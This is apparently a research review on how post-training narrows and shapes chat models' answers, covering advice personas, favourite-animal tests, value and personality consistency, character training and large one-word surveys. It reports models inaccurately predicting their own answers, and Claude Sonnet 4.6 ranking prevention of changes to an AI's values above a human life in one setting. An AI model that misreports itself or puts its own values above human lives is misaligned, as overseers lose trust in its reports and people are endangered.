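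A judge model scored each reply on a scale from challenging to soothing, and on whether it helped the person see the situation realistically and make their own choice. The two scores together determine which of five personas the reply fits. A Healer supports the person constructively, and a Stoic challenges them constructively. An Enabler comforts without helping them think or choose, a Doomer is harsh without offering a way forward, and a Technician gives neutral practical guidance.

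GPT-5.4-nano, used as the judge, classed 46% of the human replies as Healers, compared with 99.8% of GPT-5.1's, 95.5% of Claude's and 91.3% of Gemini's. The effective number of personas was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Kumar and colleagues call this persona collapse. The collapse was less extreme with two other judges, which classed about 14% of the human replies and between 55% and 92% of the models' replies as Healers. With those judges, the effective number was 4.4 to 4.7 for people and 1.4 to 3.1 for models.

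These figures measure across-prompt diversity, since each model wrote one reply per situation. The comparison also favours humans, because their replies came from a crowd. A thousand advisers who each had one fixed style would look varied when pooled, even if none of them adapted to the situation. But part of the human variety does follow the situation. In a forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, 93% of the top comments were not Healers, compared with 26% in a forum on domestic violence. The highest non-Healer share for any model in any setting was 26%, for Gemini on posters in the wrong. Top-rated comments also reflect what Reddit users enjoy reading, and GPT-5.4-nano classified 21% of them as Doomers.

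Kumar and colleagues ran the four published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 1,652 situations to find out where the reassurance came from. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. These four come from the end of base training, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Healer share (GPT-5.4-nano) | Healer share (Gemma) | Healer share (Qwen) | Effective personas (GPT-5.4-nano) | Effective personas (Gemma) | Effective personas (Qwen) |
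|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27% | 4% | 6% | 3.73 | 2.48 | 2.72 |
| SFT | 70% | 27% | 25% | 2.35 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| DPO | 78% | 43% | 46% | 2.10 | 2.99 | 3.01 |
| Final | 74% | 37% | 40% | 2.33 | 3.01 | 3.05 |

All three judges labelled more replies as Healer after post-training, but only GPT-5.4-nano's labels became less varied. The other two judges labelled most of the base model's replies as Enabler, so the shift towards Healer made their mix of labels more even. Their labels also differed from GPT-5.4-nano's on how much each training stage contributed. SFT caused nearly all of the shift by GPT-5.4-nano's labels, while DPO added slightly more than SFT by Qwen's. Post-training did not remove constructive challenge, because the base model offered almost none. Every judge labelled 3% or less of the replies as Stoic at every checkpoint, including the base model.

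Attempts to restore variety show that variety on its own is a poor goal. Kumar and colleagues first trained the finished Olmo model to imitate the human replies. This raised the effective number of personas, as labelled by GPT-5.4-nano, from 2.33 to at least 4.08, the human level. But when the human reply to a situation had the Stoic persona, the imitating models mostly replied as a Doomer. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the imitating models above the original only about a quarter of the time, both for what the advice seeker would want now and for what would help in the long run.

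They then compared 13 training methods. In the most successful, the model wrote its own replies, some guided by a rationale reconstructed from the human reply. It was trained further on whichever reply came closest to the human's approach, and then with a reward for quality that ignored the human reply. The resulting model challenged people constructively in 51% of the cases where a judge thought they needed it, and in 6% of the cases where the judge thought they didn't. A second group of 159 raters ranked it above the original 56% of the time for long-term help and 49.5% for immediate appeal. They also rated it 0.21 points more likely to do harm on a seven-point scale, although the model judges had predicted less harm.

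The gap between those two rankings matters for preference tuning, which usually relies on people's judgements at the moment of reading. Judgements of immediate appeal would have missed the improvement that raters expected from this model over the longer term. But nobody in either study received the advice or acted on it, so the long-term benefit is a prediction.

### What the comparisons leave out

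Harrington presented his results as evidence about RLHF, but he later explained that he had used the term loosely to mean whatever turns a base model into a chat model. Neither his sample nor the colour tests included a base model, so the tendency to choose octopuses could have existed before post-training. Only the advice study included a base model, but it used a question-and-answer template for that model and chat formatting for the other checkpoints, so some of the difference between the base and SFT checkpoints could come from the prompt.

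Comparisons with people are just as scarce. Harrington and the colour tester compared models with polls that used different wording and options. According to YouGov's *Britons talk about their favourite animals in their own words*, 51% of Britons like or love octopuses, but this doesn't give the share who would name one as their favourite. The advice study compared people and models on the same situations, but it has the crowd problem described above.

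Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used a better design for a simpler question. He asked 15 base models and their tuned versions for a random whole number, fixed the position where the answer had to start, and calculated the probability of every possible answer directly instead of sampling. The tuned version spread its probability less evenly in all 15 pairs. For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B spread its probability fairly evenly, while the tuned version put practically all of it on 17.

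The tuned models did not share a favourite, however. For ranges beyond 1 to 10, no number was the top answer in more than 42% of the tuned models' tests, and tuning made the number 17 more likely in ten pairs but less likely in five. Post-training can therefore make each model more repetitive without making different models agree. If the same holds for animals, narrowing alone does not explain why the octopus dominates. On impersonal prompts such as "Name a tree", *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) did find the most agreement among heavily post-trained models, but those models differ from the others in more than their training.

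### Other explanations for the agreement

Developers train base models on much of the same web text, so the models may start with similar tastes. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models can keep tastes from pretraining. They had reward models score every word in the vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same human judgements. The original pretrained models differed in the same way. Although this example is about disagreement, it complicates any explanation based on RLHF. A reward model could score "octopus" highly because of its base model, and tuning would then amplify a taste that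 no human annotator had expressed.

**Copying between models.** If one model often answers "octopus" and its answers end up in another's training data, the second may give that answer too. The summarisation models picked up their teacher's template in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a similar case over several model generations. OpenAI unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 67% of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used for SFT on GPT-5.5.

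The goblin case also partly supports Harrington's explanation, because training aimed at one personality changed answers given outside it. But the reward had directly favoured creature words. Harrington's explanation requires a stronger effect, in which rewarding friendliness changes a taste that was not itself rewarded.

If a model declines to name a favourite animal in 90 of 100 trials and answers "octopus" in the other ten, its answers look unanimous when the tester counts only animals. Prompts that demand just a name get models to answer instead of refusing, but may produce a different animal from the one they would name without that demand. Refusals are also answers, so a model that always refuses is as repetitive as one that always answers "octopus".

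Developers write down how they want their models to handle personal questions. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to present opinions as subjective, avoid taking sides between presidents, and make no confident claims about having experiences. Anthropic's *System Prompts* include an instruction for Claude 4 models to answer innocuous questions about their preferences as if they were hypothetical, without mentioning that they are doing so. This instruction applies in Anthropic's apps but not through the API, which may explain why Claude Sonnet 4 mostly refused to choose when Harrington used the API. Some developers also train a character into the model. If several of them ask for a curious, playful and intelligent character, their models could have similar favourites for that reason, without any collapse.

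### Asking every checkpoint of one model

These causes would make the octopus appear at different points in training. A researcher could separate them by putting the same question to every saved checkpoint of one open model, as Kumar and colleagues did with advice. For the base model, the question has to be rewritten as an unfinished sentence. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) does this with sets of fifty openings such as "My favorite animal is the". Every checkpoint should get both the unfinished sentences and the chat question, so that an effect of format isn't mistaken for an effect of training. Some openings should have an AI assistant as the speaker, because an ordinary first-person sentence implies a human speaker.

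For each checkpoint, the researcher would calculate the probability of every animal, as Ansari did for numbers, and record refusals separately. The effective number of answers would show when the range narrows, and the top animal would show when the particular favourite emerges, which may be at a different stage.

| Suspected cause | When octopuses would become common | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
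| Shared web text | Already in the base model | Compare base models trained on different text |
| Other models' answers | After SFT | Remove those answers and train again |
| People's preferences between answers | After DPO or RLHF | Check how often people prefer the octopus answer |
| Instructions for a persona | Only when the system prompt is present | Change or remove the prompt |
| A friendly character spreading to tastes | After the stage that trains the character | Train an aloof character from the same checkpoint, with no animals in the data |

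Two of these causes could still produce similar results. Recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, so a new base model might already favour octopuses because it has learned from older chat models. Testing a base model whose training text ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would help to distinguish the two causes. The experiment also needs a few hundred people to answer the same question in one word, to show how far each checkpoint's answers are from the spread of people's real favourites.

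## Whether tuned models keep the same answer when the question changes

A chat model that names the octopus every time it is asked the same question may still give a different answer when the question is reworded. If its narrow range of answers comes from a settled taste or opinion, the answers should stay the same when the wording, order or setting of the question changes.

### Asking for the second favourite first

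Eric Schwitzgebel described an experiment with the order of questions in a December 2025 blog post, *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*. He asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal ten times each, always in a new chat. They named the octopus in 37 of the 40 chats, and Gemini named the dolphin in the other three. Harrington's 22 models had given much less uniform answers, and Schwitzgebel thought the choice of models, the exact prompt or recent updates might explain the difference.

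He then started 12 new chats, three per model, by asking for the model's second-favourite animal. The models named the octopus in 11 of them. When he then asked for the favourite, they named crows, ravens or the crow family in eight chats, the octopus in two, and an owl and a humpback whale in one each. Based on these counts, two new chats with the same model would agree on the favourite about 90% of the time if both opened by asking for it, but about 14% of the time if one opened by asking for the second favourite instead. The 14% figure is rough because it is based on three chats per model.

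The switch to crows is consistent within a chat. Earlier turns are part of the prompt, and a model that has just called the octopus its second favourite would contradict itself by also calling it the favourite, as Gemini did once. The models are inconsistent between chats, where they gave the octopus whichever place the first question asked about. A plausible reading is that these models answer "octopus" to almost any request for an animal they like, and that the word "second" does little to change this.

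The models also wrongly predicted how they would have answered a different question. In ten chats where a model had put the octopus second, Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for its favourite at the start. Every model answered no or probably not. Asked how often they would name the octopus as their favourite, ChatGPT and Grok estimated at or near 0%, Claude between 2% and 25%, and Gemini 0% in one chat and 30% in another. In his first set of chats, the actual figures had been 100% for ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, and 70% for Gemini. He chose a matter of taste because a model can predict its answer to a factual question just by knowing the fact.

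Questions about ice cream gave a similar result in two of the four models. ChatGPT and Grok tended to answer "mint chocolate chip" when asked for their favourite flavour, and also when asked first for their second favourite. In the second case, they then answered that they would not have named it as their favourite. Claude and Gemini gave less consistent answers about ice cream to begin with.

One reply is that the models were not inconsistent, because each conversation creates its own speaker. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people who talk to a chat model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. A chat that opens with a question about second favourites might then create a speaker who likes crows best. Schwitzgebel answered that the models' prediction, "I would still have said crow", is wrong even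 so. If the first question creates the speaker, the accurate reply would have been that a different question would have created someone else, who likes octopuses best. If the speaker was there before the first question, it would have said "octopus".

A reader who tried the same questions on Claude Opus 4.5 got a better description. The model ranked crows first and octopuses second, then added that it had made up the ranking during the conversation instead of looking it up in a stable set of preferences. Users want to know whether the advice they get in two chats will agree, and the number of speakers hardly matters to them.

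### The same value question in several wordings

Researchers have asked models many more questions about moral and political opinions, which matter more than favourite animals. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages. GPT-4 wrote the questions and several paraphrases of each. For example, "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" became "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The study compared answers across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia should be legal.

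The researchers expected inconsistency but mostly didn't find it. Models with 34 billion or more parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. Surprisingly, base models were generally more consistent than their tuned versions. The figures below measure inconsistency across related questions on the same US topic. Zero means that the answers never change, and about 0.46 is the highest possible score when there are two options.

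| | Average over topics | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The tuned model was perfectly consistent on women's rights and scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model was moderately consistent on every topic. People's consistency varied by topic in the same way as the tuned model's. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a person can object to euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

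Paraphrases test more directly whether answers stay consistent when a question is reworded. On this test, tuning probably made Llama 3 more consistent and the other models less consistent, but the paper contradicts itself about Llama 3. One sentence says the tuned version was 33% less consistent than the base version, then contrasts it with the other tuned models, which were also less consistent than their base versions. The contrast only makes sense if Llama 3 became more consistent, and a figure caption lists it as the exception.

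Moore and colleagues' measure of consistency may favour base models because it compares the probabilities of the options, not just the top answer. If a model gives "yes" 55% under one wording and 45% under another, its top answer flips, but its inconsistency score is close to zero because the probabilities barely moved. A model that goes from 95% to 5% also flips once, but its score is most of the way to the maximum. A base model that is undecided about everything would therefore look consistent, and the narrow band of base-model scores in the table fits this explanation. The measure puts people at a disadvantage because they gave one answer per question, so any change of answer counted in full.

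### What a reliable personality score measures

Personality questionnaires seem to give the opposite result. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reported that three equivalent prompts gave the same model significantly different personality scores. But Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, found that scores could be highly reliable, provided the model had been instruction-tuned.

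Eighteen models each answered two standard questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Each item is a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the model rates how well it fits. The prompts combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale, which produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched the biography, such as one describing someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli.

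One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which for k items is

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − Σ s_i² / s_total²).

Here s_i² is the variance of item i across respondents, and s_total² is the variance of their total scores. If respondents who rate themselves as talkative also rate themselves as outgoing, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are uncorrelated, alpha is about zero. Alpha is negative when the items tend to be negatively correlated, which can happen if a model agrees with every statement, including opposites.

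The tuned model Flan-PaLM 62B averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on measures of reliability, which reflect how consistently a model answers different questions about the same trait. For its base model, PaLM 62B, one of these measures, Cronbach's alpha, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 depending on the trait. Scores on two questionnaires meant to measure the same five traits correlated at about 0.8 for the tuned Llama 2 70B and at zero for its base version. All the base models failed this check of agreement between the questionnaires.

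These results don't contradict Moore and colleagues, because alpha measures whether answers to different items fit together across a crowd of simulated people, not whether an answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Alpha also requires those people to differ, so a model that gave identical ratings whatever the prompt would be perfectly consistent under rewording but would have no variance from which to calculate alpha. The work by Serapio-García and colleagues therefore shows that tuned models are better at keeping to a character that the prompt describes. A base model whose ratings depend little on either the biography or the statement could do badly on this test and still give steady answers when someone paraphrases a question.

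Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, came closer to testing a model's own answers. They gave personality and self-regulation questionnaires to six small base models and their tuned versions, without assigning them invented biographies. Tuned models varied 40% less on the personality traits and 45% less on self-regulation, and the drop was statistically significant for every trait except agreeableness. But the analysis pooled 27 answers to each item, from three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats. Tuning could therefore have produced the whole drop by making answers to the same prompt more alike, without making them more consistent when the prompt changes.

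Models' steady answers about a trait also did little to predict their behaviour. Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models five tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model gives in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it gave in.

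### Testing one model before and after tuning

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that most studies of how rewording a question affects a model's answers compare different models instead of one model before and after training. These studies therefore can't show what tuning changed.

In direct comparisons with base models, tuning has not reliably made answers more consistent. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) measured how sensitive models are to misspellings, rewordings and format changes that leave the request the same. Models with conventional instruction tuning were often more sensitive than their base models, and Llama 3 8B was more sensitive with every training set. The researchers also varied how much weight training gave to errors on the prompt and on the response. The conventional setting gave the lowest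 sensitivity in only one of 15 combinations of model and data, and giving less weight to the response consistently reduced sensitivity. These were benchmark tasks, where a change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Recent models still often change their answers in this way, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatch rates above 23% in some tests.

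For opinions, the clearest evidence about cause comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They started from three base models and chose survey questions whose majority answers differ between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Their training data mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions, from only one group's answers to only the other's. They trained on 25 rewordings of each question and kept the original wording for the test.

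The tuned models kept the learned opinions when asked the questions in their original wording. When one group supplied most of the training answers, the tuned model sided with that group on a share of the questions even larger than the group's share of the training answers. This happened with every base model and every pair of groups when the models answered directly, but much less when they reasoned first. Training on many versions of a question can therefore produce a narrow opinion that stays the same when the question is reworded.

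How easily a model's opinion could be changed depended on when the model had learned it. Liu and colleagues used five kinds of intervention to try to flip Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the party questions. One of these, Override, acts while the model is answering. It flipped only 2% of answers in models that leaned Republican after SFT and still did after a second training stage. Among models that were neutral after SFT, it flipped 10% of answers in those that the second stage made lean Republican, 39% in those it made lean Democratic, and 58% in those that stayed neutral. Two models can therefore give the same answers in an ordinary survey but differ greatly in how easily a user could change them.

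### Changing the task around the question

Paraphrasing is a mild test for the largest models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o ranked its preferences in much the same way when the prompt asked which option it would select instead of which it preferred, and when the options were labelled with letters, numbers or colours. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested a bigger change. They had five tuned models choose between pairs of countries, for example on which has better "vibes" or a more interesting culture, both as a standalone question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

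For Llama 3.3 70B, switching between these settings significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with significant changes in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing a shutdown of the AI itself. The broad order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but this average obscures differences in the details, some of which matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video-blog setting and for none in the other three settings.

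Whether this counts as inconsistency depends on whose view the answer expresses. A video blog script expresses the view of the person who will read it out, so a good ghostwriter would change the answer too. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's own preferences from its guesses about what the user wants. They suspect that the sensitivity comes from pretraining on sources with different values, but they tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning increased or reduced it.

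Personality scores follow a similar pattern. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), they barely changed over five repeats under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or event. The shifts were limited in plain chat models and much larger in some agent systems built on top of them.

### Training a steady character

Developers also work on consistency directly through character training, which is post-training that gives the assistant a particular personality. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this but have not published their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released an open version in *Open Character Training* and used it to give three small tuned models 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

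The process starts with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous character. A larger teacher model answers a set of prompts in character using the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO then treats the teacher's answers as preferred and the model's own as rejected, so the preferences come from a written description rather than people's judgements.

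Next, the model writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a long encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. SFT on this material teaches it details that are not in the constitution. For instance, a nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

Maiya and colleagues then tested rewording consistency in manner instead of content. In one test, they added instructions to stop role-playing and answer naturally, and a classifier tried to tell which of the 11 characters had written each reply. On average, the classifier identified trained characters more accurately than characters set by a system prompt, which often fell back into the usual helpful-assistant style. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained one continued after "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score,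 where 1 is perfect, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had been through DPO but not the self-writing stage.

Character training also made different models more alike. The researchers repeatedly offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge model inferred the choice from each reply, and the researchers ranked the traits from thousands of these choices. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving constitution. The same model served as both teacher and judge, which could have inflated the agreement. Still, the convergence has a known cause, because the researchers deliberately trained all three models on the same constitution.

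*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied the method to nine recent models from different developers, using 144 traits and about 10,000 choices per model. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.76, and the highest was 0.91, between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. "Structured" ranked first for six of the nine models and no lower than ninth for the rest. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" ranked near the bottom for all nine. The rankings differed most for traits in the middle of the list, such as "poetic" and "playful".

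This agreement is weaker evidence of a shared goal than it looks. The task was to answer a user's request, and a structured manner suits most requests whatever a model's character. Krishna and colleagues list other possible causes, including similar training text, overlapping pools of annotators and similar safety rules, and they tested no base models, which could have helped to separate these causes. Their comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, is better evidence about training. The two probably share a base model, yet "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. If they do share one, later training caused these changes, which fit OpenAI's stated aim of making its models less flattering.

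Developers may therefore intend some narrowing on personal questions, as part of giving the assistant a steady character. Schwitzgebel's results partly fit this. The models justified choosing the octopus by its intelligence, and the main alternatives, crows and dolphins, are also known for intelligence. When he changed the order of the questions, the models named different animals of the same type. But a curious and thoughtful character could name many clever or interesting animals, so aiming for a steady character doesn't explain why the first answer is nearly always the octopus.

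## The same open-ended questions put to dozens of models

Most open-ended requests to chat models are for writing, explanations or ideas, and only a small share are about favourite animals or personality traits. Two large studies tested whether models repeat themselves and each other on a wider range of questions. Jiang and colleagues took questions from real users and compared whole answers by their embeddings, while Parikh asked for single words and counted them.

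### 26,000 questions from real users

Jiang and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They kept the 37,426 harmless English queries of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o then identified those that could have several equally valid answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended queries. About 58% ask for creative content such as a poem or a joke, 15% for ideas, and 4% for personal advice. A query can belong to several categories.

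Three people judged each of 100 of these queries, and a majority considered 89 of them open-ended. In 35% of the judgements the query had more than 20 reasonable answers, and in 19% it had fewer than three. One listed example asks the model to paraphrase a sentence about a web domain, and answers to that should be similar. But openness made surprisingly little difference to the models' answers, which had an average similarity of 0.80 on queries that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 on the rest.

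The main experiment put 100 of the queries to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per model to each query. In the full results from the October 2026 version, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8 for 70% of queries and above 0.9 for 34%. Larger models generally gave more similar answers. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models, the share of queries above 0.8 was 24% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), 66% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 74% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

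Different models also gave similar answers. GPT-4o's answers had an average similarity of 0.88 with each other and 0.81 with DeepSeek-V3's, so switching to another company's model added only a little variety. Answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had an average similarity of 0.75 with each other, which is lower than the similarity between the two large models' answers.

A second test pooled 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a query and picked out the 50 most alike. If every model had a distinctive answer, all 50 would come from a single model. On average they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number is hard to interpret without a second reference point. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would come from about 22 models, so eight suggests partial overlap. The equivalent count for 25 people is unknown.

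Jiang and colleagues also tested rewording. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 queries, and 42 models answered every version 20 times. Similarity averaged 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to the original and to a paraphrase. Two answers with a similarity of 0.78 often don't share an idea, so these scores don't show that the models kept the same ideas after rewording. The models may therefore be less consistent than they appear here, where they seem to do much better than when the question about their second-favourite animal came first.

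### Different ideas with similar embeddings

Schaeffer and colleagues showed this with answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang's team. They wanted to know how similar two answers to the same prompt are when the answers express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways. In one, a language model read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and labelled each answer's main idea. In the other, an algorithm grouped the embeddings of answers to 50 prompts, and pairs from different groups counted as different ideas.

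| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs (Jiang and colleagues, high-temperature test) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by groups of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Jiang's team treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but a sizeable share of pairs with different ideas also score that high. Even so, pairs in the original experiment (first row) were above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas (the other two rows).

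That gap is evidence that many answers share an idea, but not that they do so unusually often. The baseline excludes pairs with the same idea, so any collection with some repeated ideas would exceed it, even one written by people. Only human answers to the same prompts could show whether models repeat ideas more than a group of people does. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

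They also corrected the study's best-known example. The original paper reported that 25 models' metaphors about time formed "just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers. The October 2026 version calls them "visual clusters" and describes the river as dominant and the weaver as secondary. A language model labelled the metaphor in each answer from the 43 shared models, and 90% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. In answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the correction hardly makes the models look more varied, because one answer dominates instead of two.

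Time was also a favourable example for the original argument. Of 12 topics, including love, travel and food, it had the second-highest share of answers using the most common idea. The comparison with a river is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so people asked for a metaphor about time may well choose it often too. But the newer models did not seem more varied overall. Their answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805 across the 12 topics, about the same as in the original study.

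### Human ratings, reward models and judges

People often disagree about which answer to an open-ended question is best, so quality alone may not explain why models repeat the same ones. To find out what people think of the alternatives, Jiang and colleagues chose 50 queries, sorted the models' answers to each into 15 groups and took one answer from each group. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and another 25 compared each of ten pairs of answers per query, giving 31,250 judgements in total. For some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

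The researchers then compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score. Six reward models had an average correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings, and language models acting as judges had 0.31. The probability a language model assigned to the answer, which doesn't directly measure quality, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.36.

These correlations are weak, which is a problem for preference tuning. If people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one higher, training will make that answer more likely and the other less likely. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models and judges do especially badly in this situation, because the correlations fell when they looked only at answers with similar human ratings or answers that people disagreed about.

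The evidence for this further claim is mixed. Correlations usually fall when the range of ratings is narrower, even if the scores are as good as before. The size of the drop also depended on how the researchers chose the answers. When they took the 40% with the closest ratings across all queries, the reward models' correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.16. When they chose answers with close ratings within each query, it stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. For the 30 most disputed answers, it ranged from −0.07 to 0.38 depending on the measure of disagreement. Parikh says the study shows that reward models and judges prefer the most common answers, but a correlation with human ratings doesn't measure that preference.

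### One word from each of 105 models

The One-Word Census avoids the problem with embeddings by using one-word answers, which either match or don't. Parikh gave 105 models the same 96 prompts eight times each, in a new conversation every time, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. Of the prompts, 95 name a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other is "Pick a word." A script converted the replies to lower case, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted the matches. There were 78,348 valid answers.

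When asked to pick any English word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The next most common answers were "apple", "ephemeral", "hello" and "lantern", each at 5% or less. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Sahara accounted for 99% of answers for deserts, oak for 95% for trees, hammer for 95% for tools, and carrot for 92% for vegetables. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. The models agreed least on categories without an obvious typical member, such as virtues, where honesty was the most common answer at 23%.

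The one-word rule could have caused some of this agreement by ruling out longer answers, so Parikh asked the questions again without it and recorded the first definite answer in each reply. Oak's share stayed about the same, at 95%, and rose fell from 93% of the flower answers to 85%. Names were the exception, as the most common painter was Picasso with the rule and Vincent van Gogh without it.

Models that avoid the most common answer mostly agree on a substitute. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup, and Tesla 95% of the inventors other than Edison. Similarly, most models that had already named the octopus as their second favourite animal then chose crows or ravens.

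### Surprisal, a score for unusual answers

To compare models, Parikh gives each one a score called answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unexpected its answers are to someone who has seen all the other models' answers. The surprisal of a single answer is

s = −log₂[ (n + 1) / (N + V) ].

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of different answers all the models gave in that category. The added 1 and V keep the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer.

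The models gave 816 valid answers to "Pick a word", using 122 different words, and 372 of the answers were "serendipity". Suppose one model gave eight of the answers and said "serendipity" once. The other models then gave 808 answers, of which 371 were "serendipity". Adding one to the count for each of the 122 words makes the fraction 372/930, or 0.4, which is a surprisal of 1.3 bits. If the same model also said "lantern" once, which was given 24 times overall, that answer has a surprisal of 5.3 bits. A word that no other model chose has a surprisal of 9.9 bits. Each extra bit means the answer was half as likely among the other models.

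A model's score is the average over its answers in all categories, so a low score means the model usually gives the same answers as the others. The scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. They depend on which models are in the comparison, but the ranking is stable. When Parikh scored each model only against unrelated models, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.993.

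### Favourite animals and the first animal that comes up

One of the 96 prompts is "Name an animal", which asks for any example, whereas Harrington asked for a favourite. Octopuses made up 37% of the answers from Harrington's 22 models, well below the 58% for the most common answer in the median Census category. If models agree at least as much when nobody asks what they like, a shared favourite doesn't need a special explanation based on their characters.

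Models that had to name a colour answered "blue" 81% of the time, and models also tend to give blue as their favourite colour. A model that answers "blue" to almost any question about colours would appear to have a favourite even if it had no preference.

The same may not be true of the octopus. Harrington's models switched to dogs when he asked for the best animal, which suggests that the word "favourite" affects the choice. The Census transcripts are public, so it would be easy to count how often each model's answer is "octopus" when it is asked only to name an animal. If that is rare, the octopus answer is specific to questions about favourites.

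Wording affected how varied the answers were in the Census too. "Name a gemstone" produced one of the most varied sets of answers, and diamond, the most common, made up 30% of them. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond.

### Compared with people

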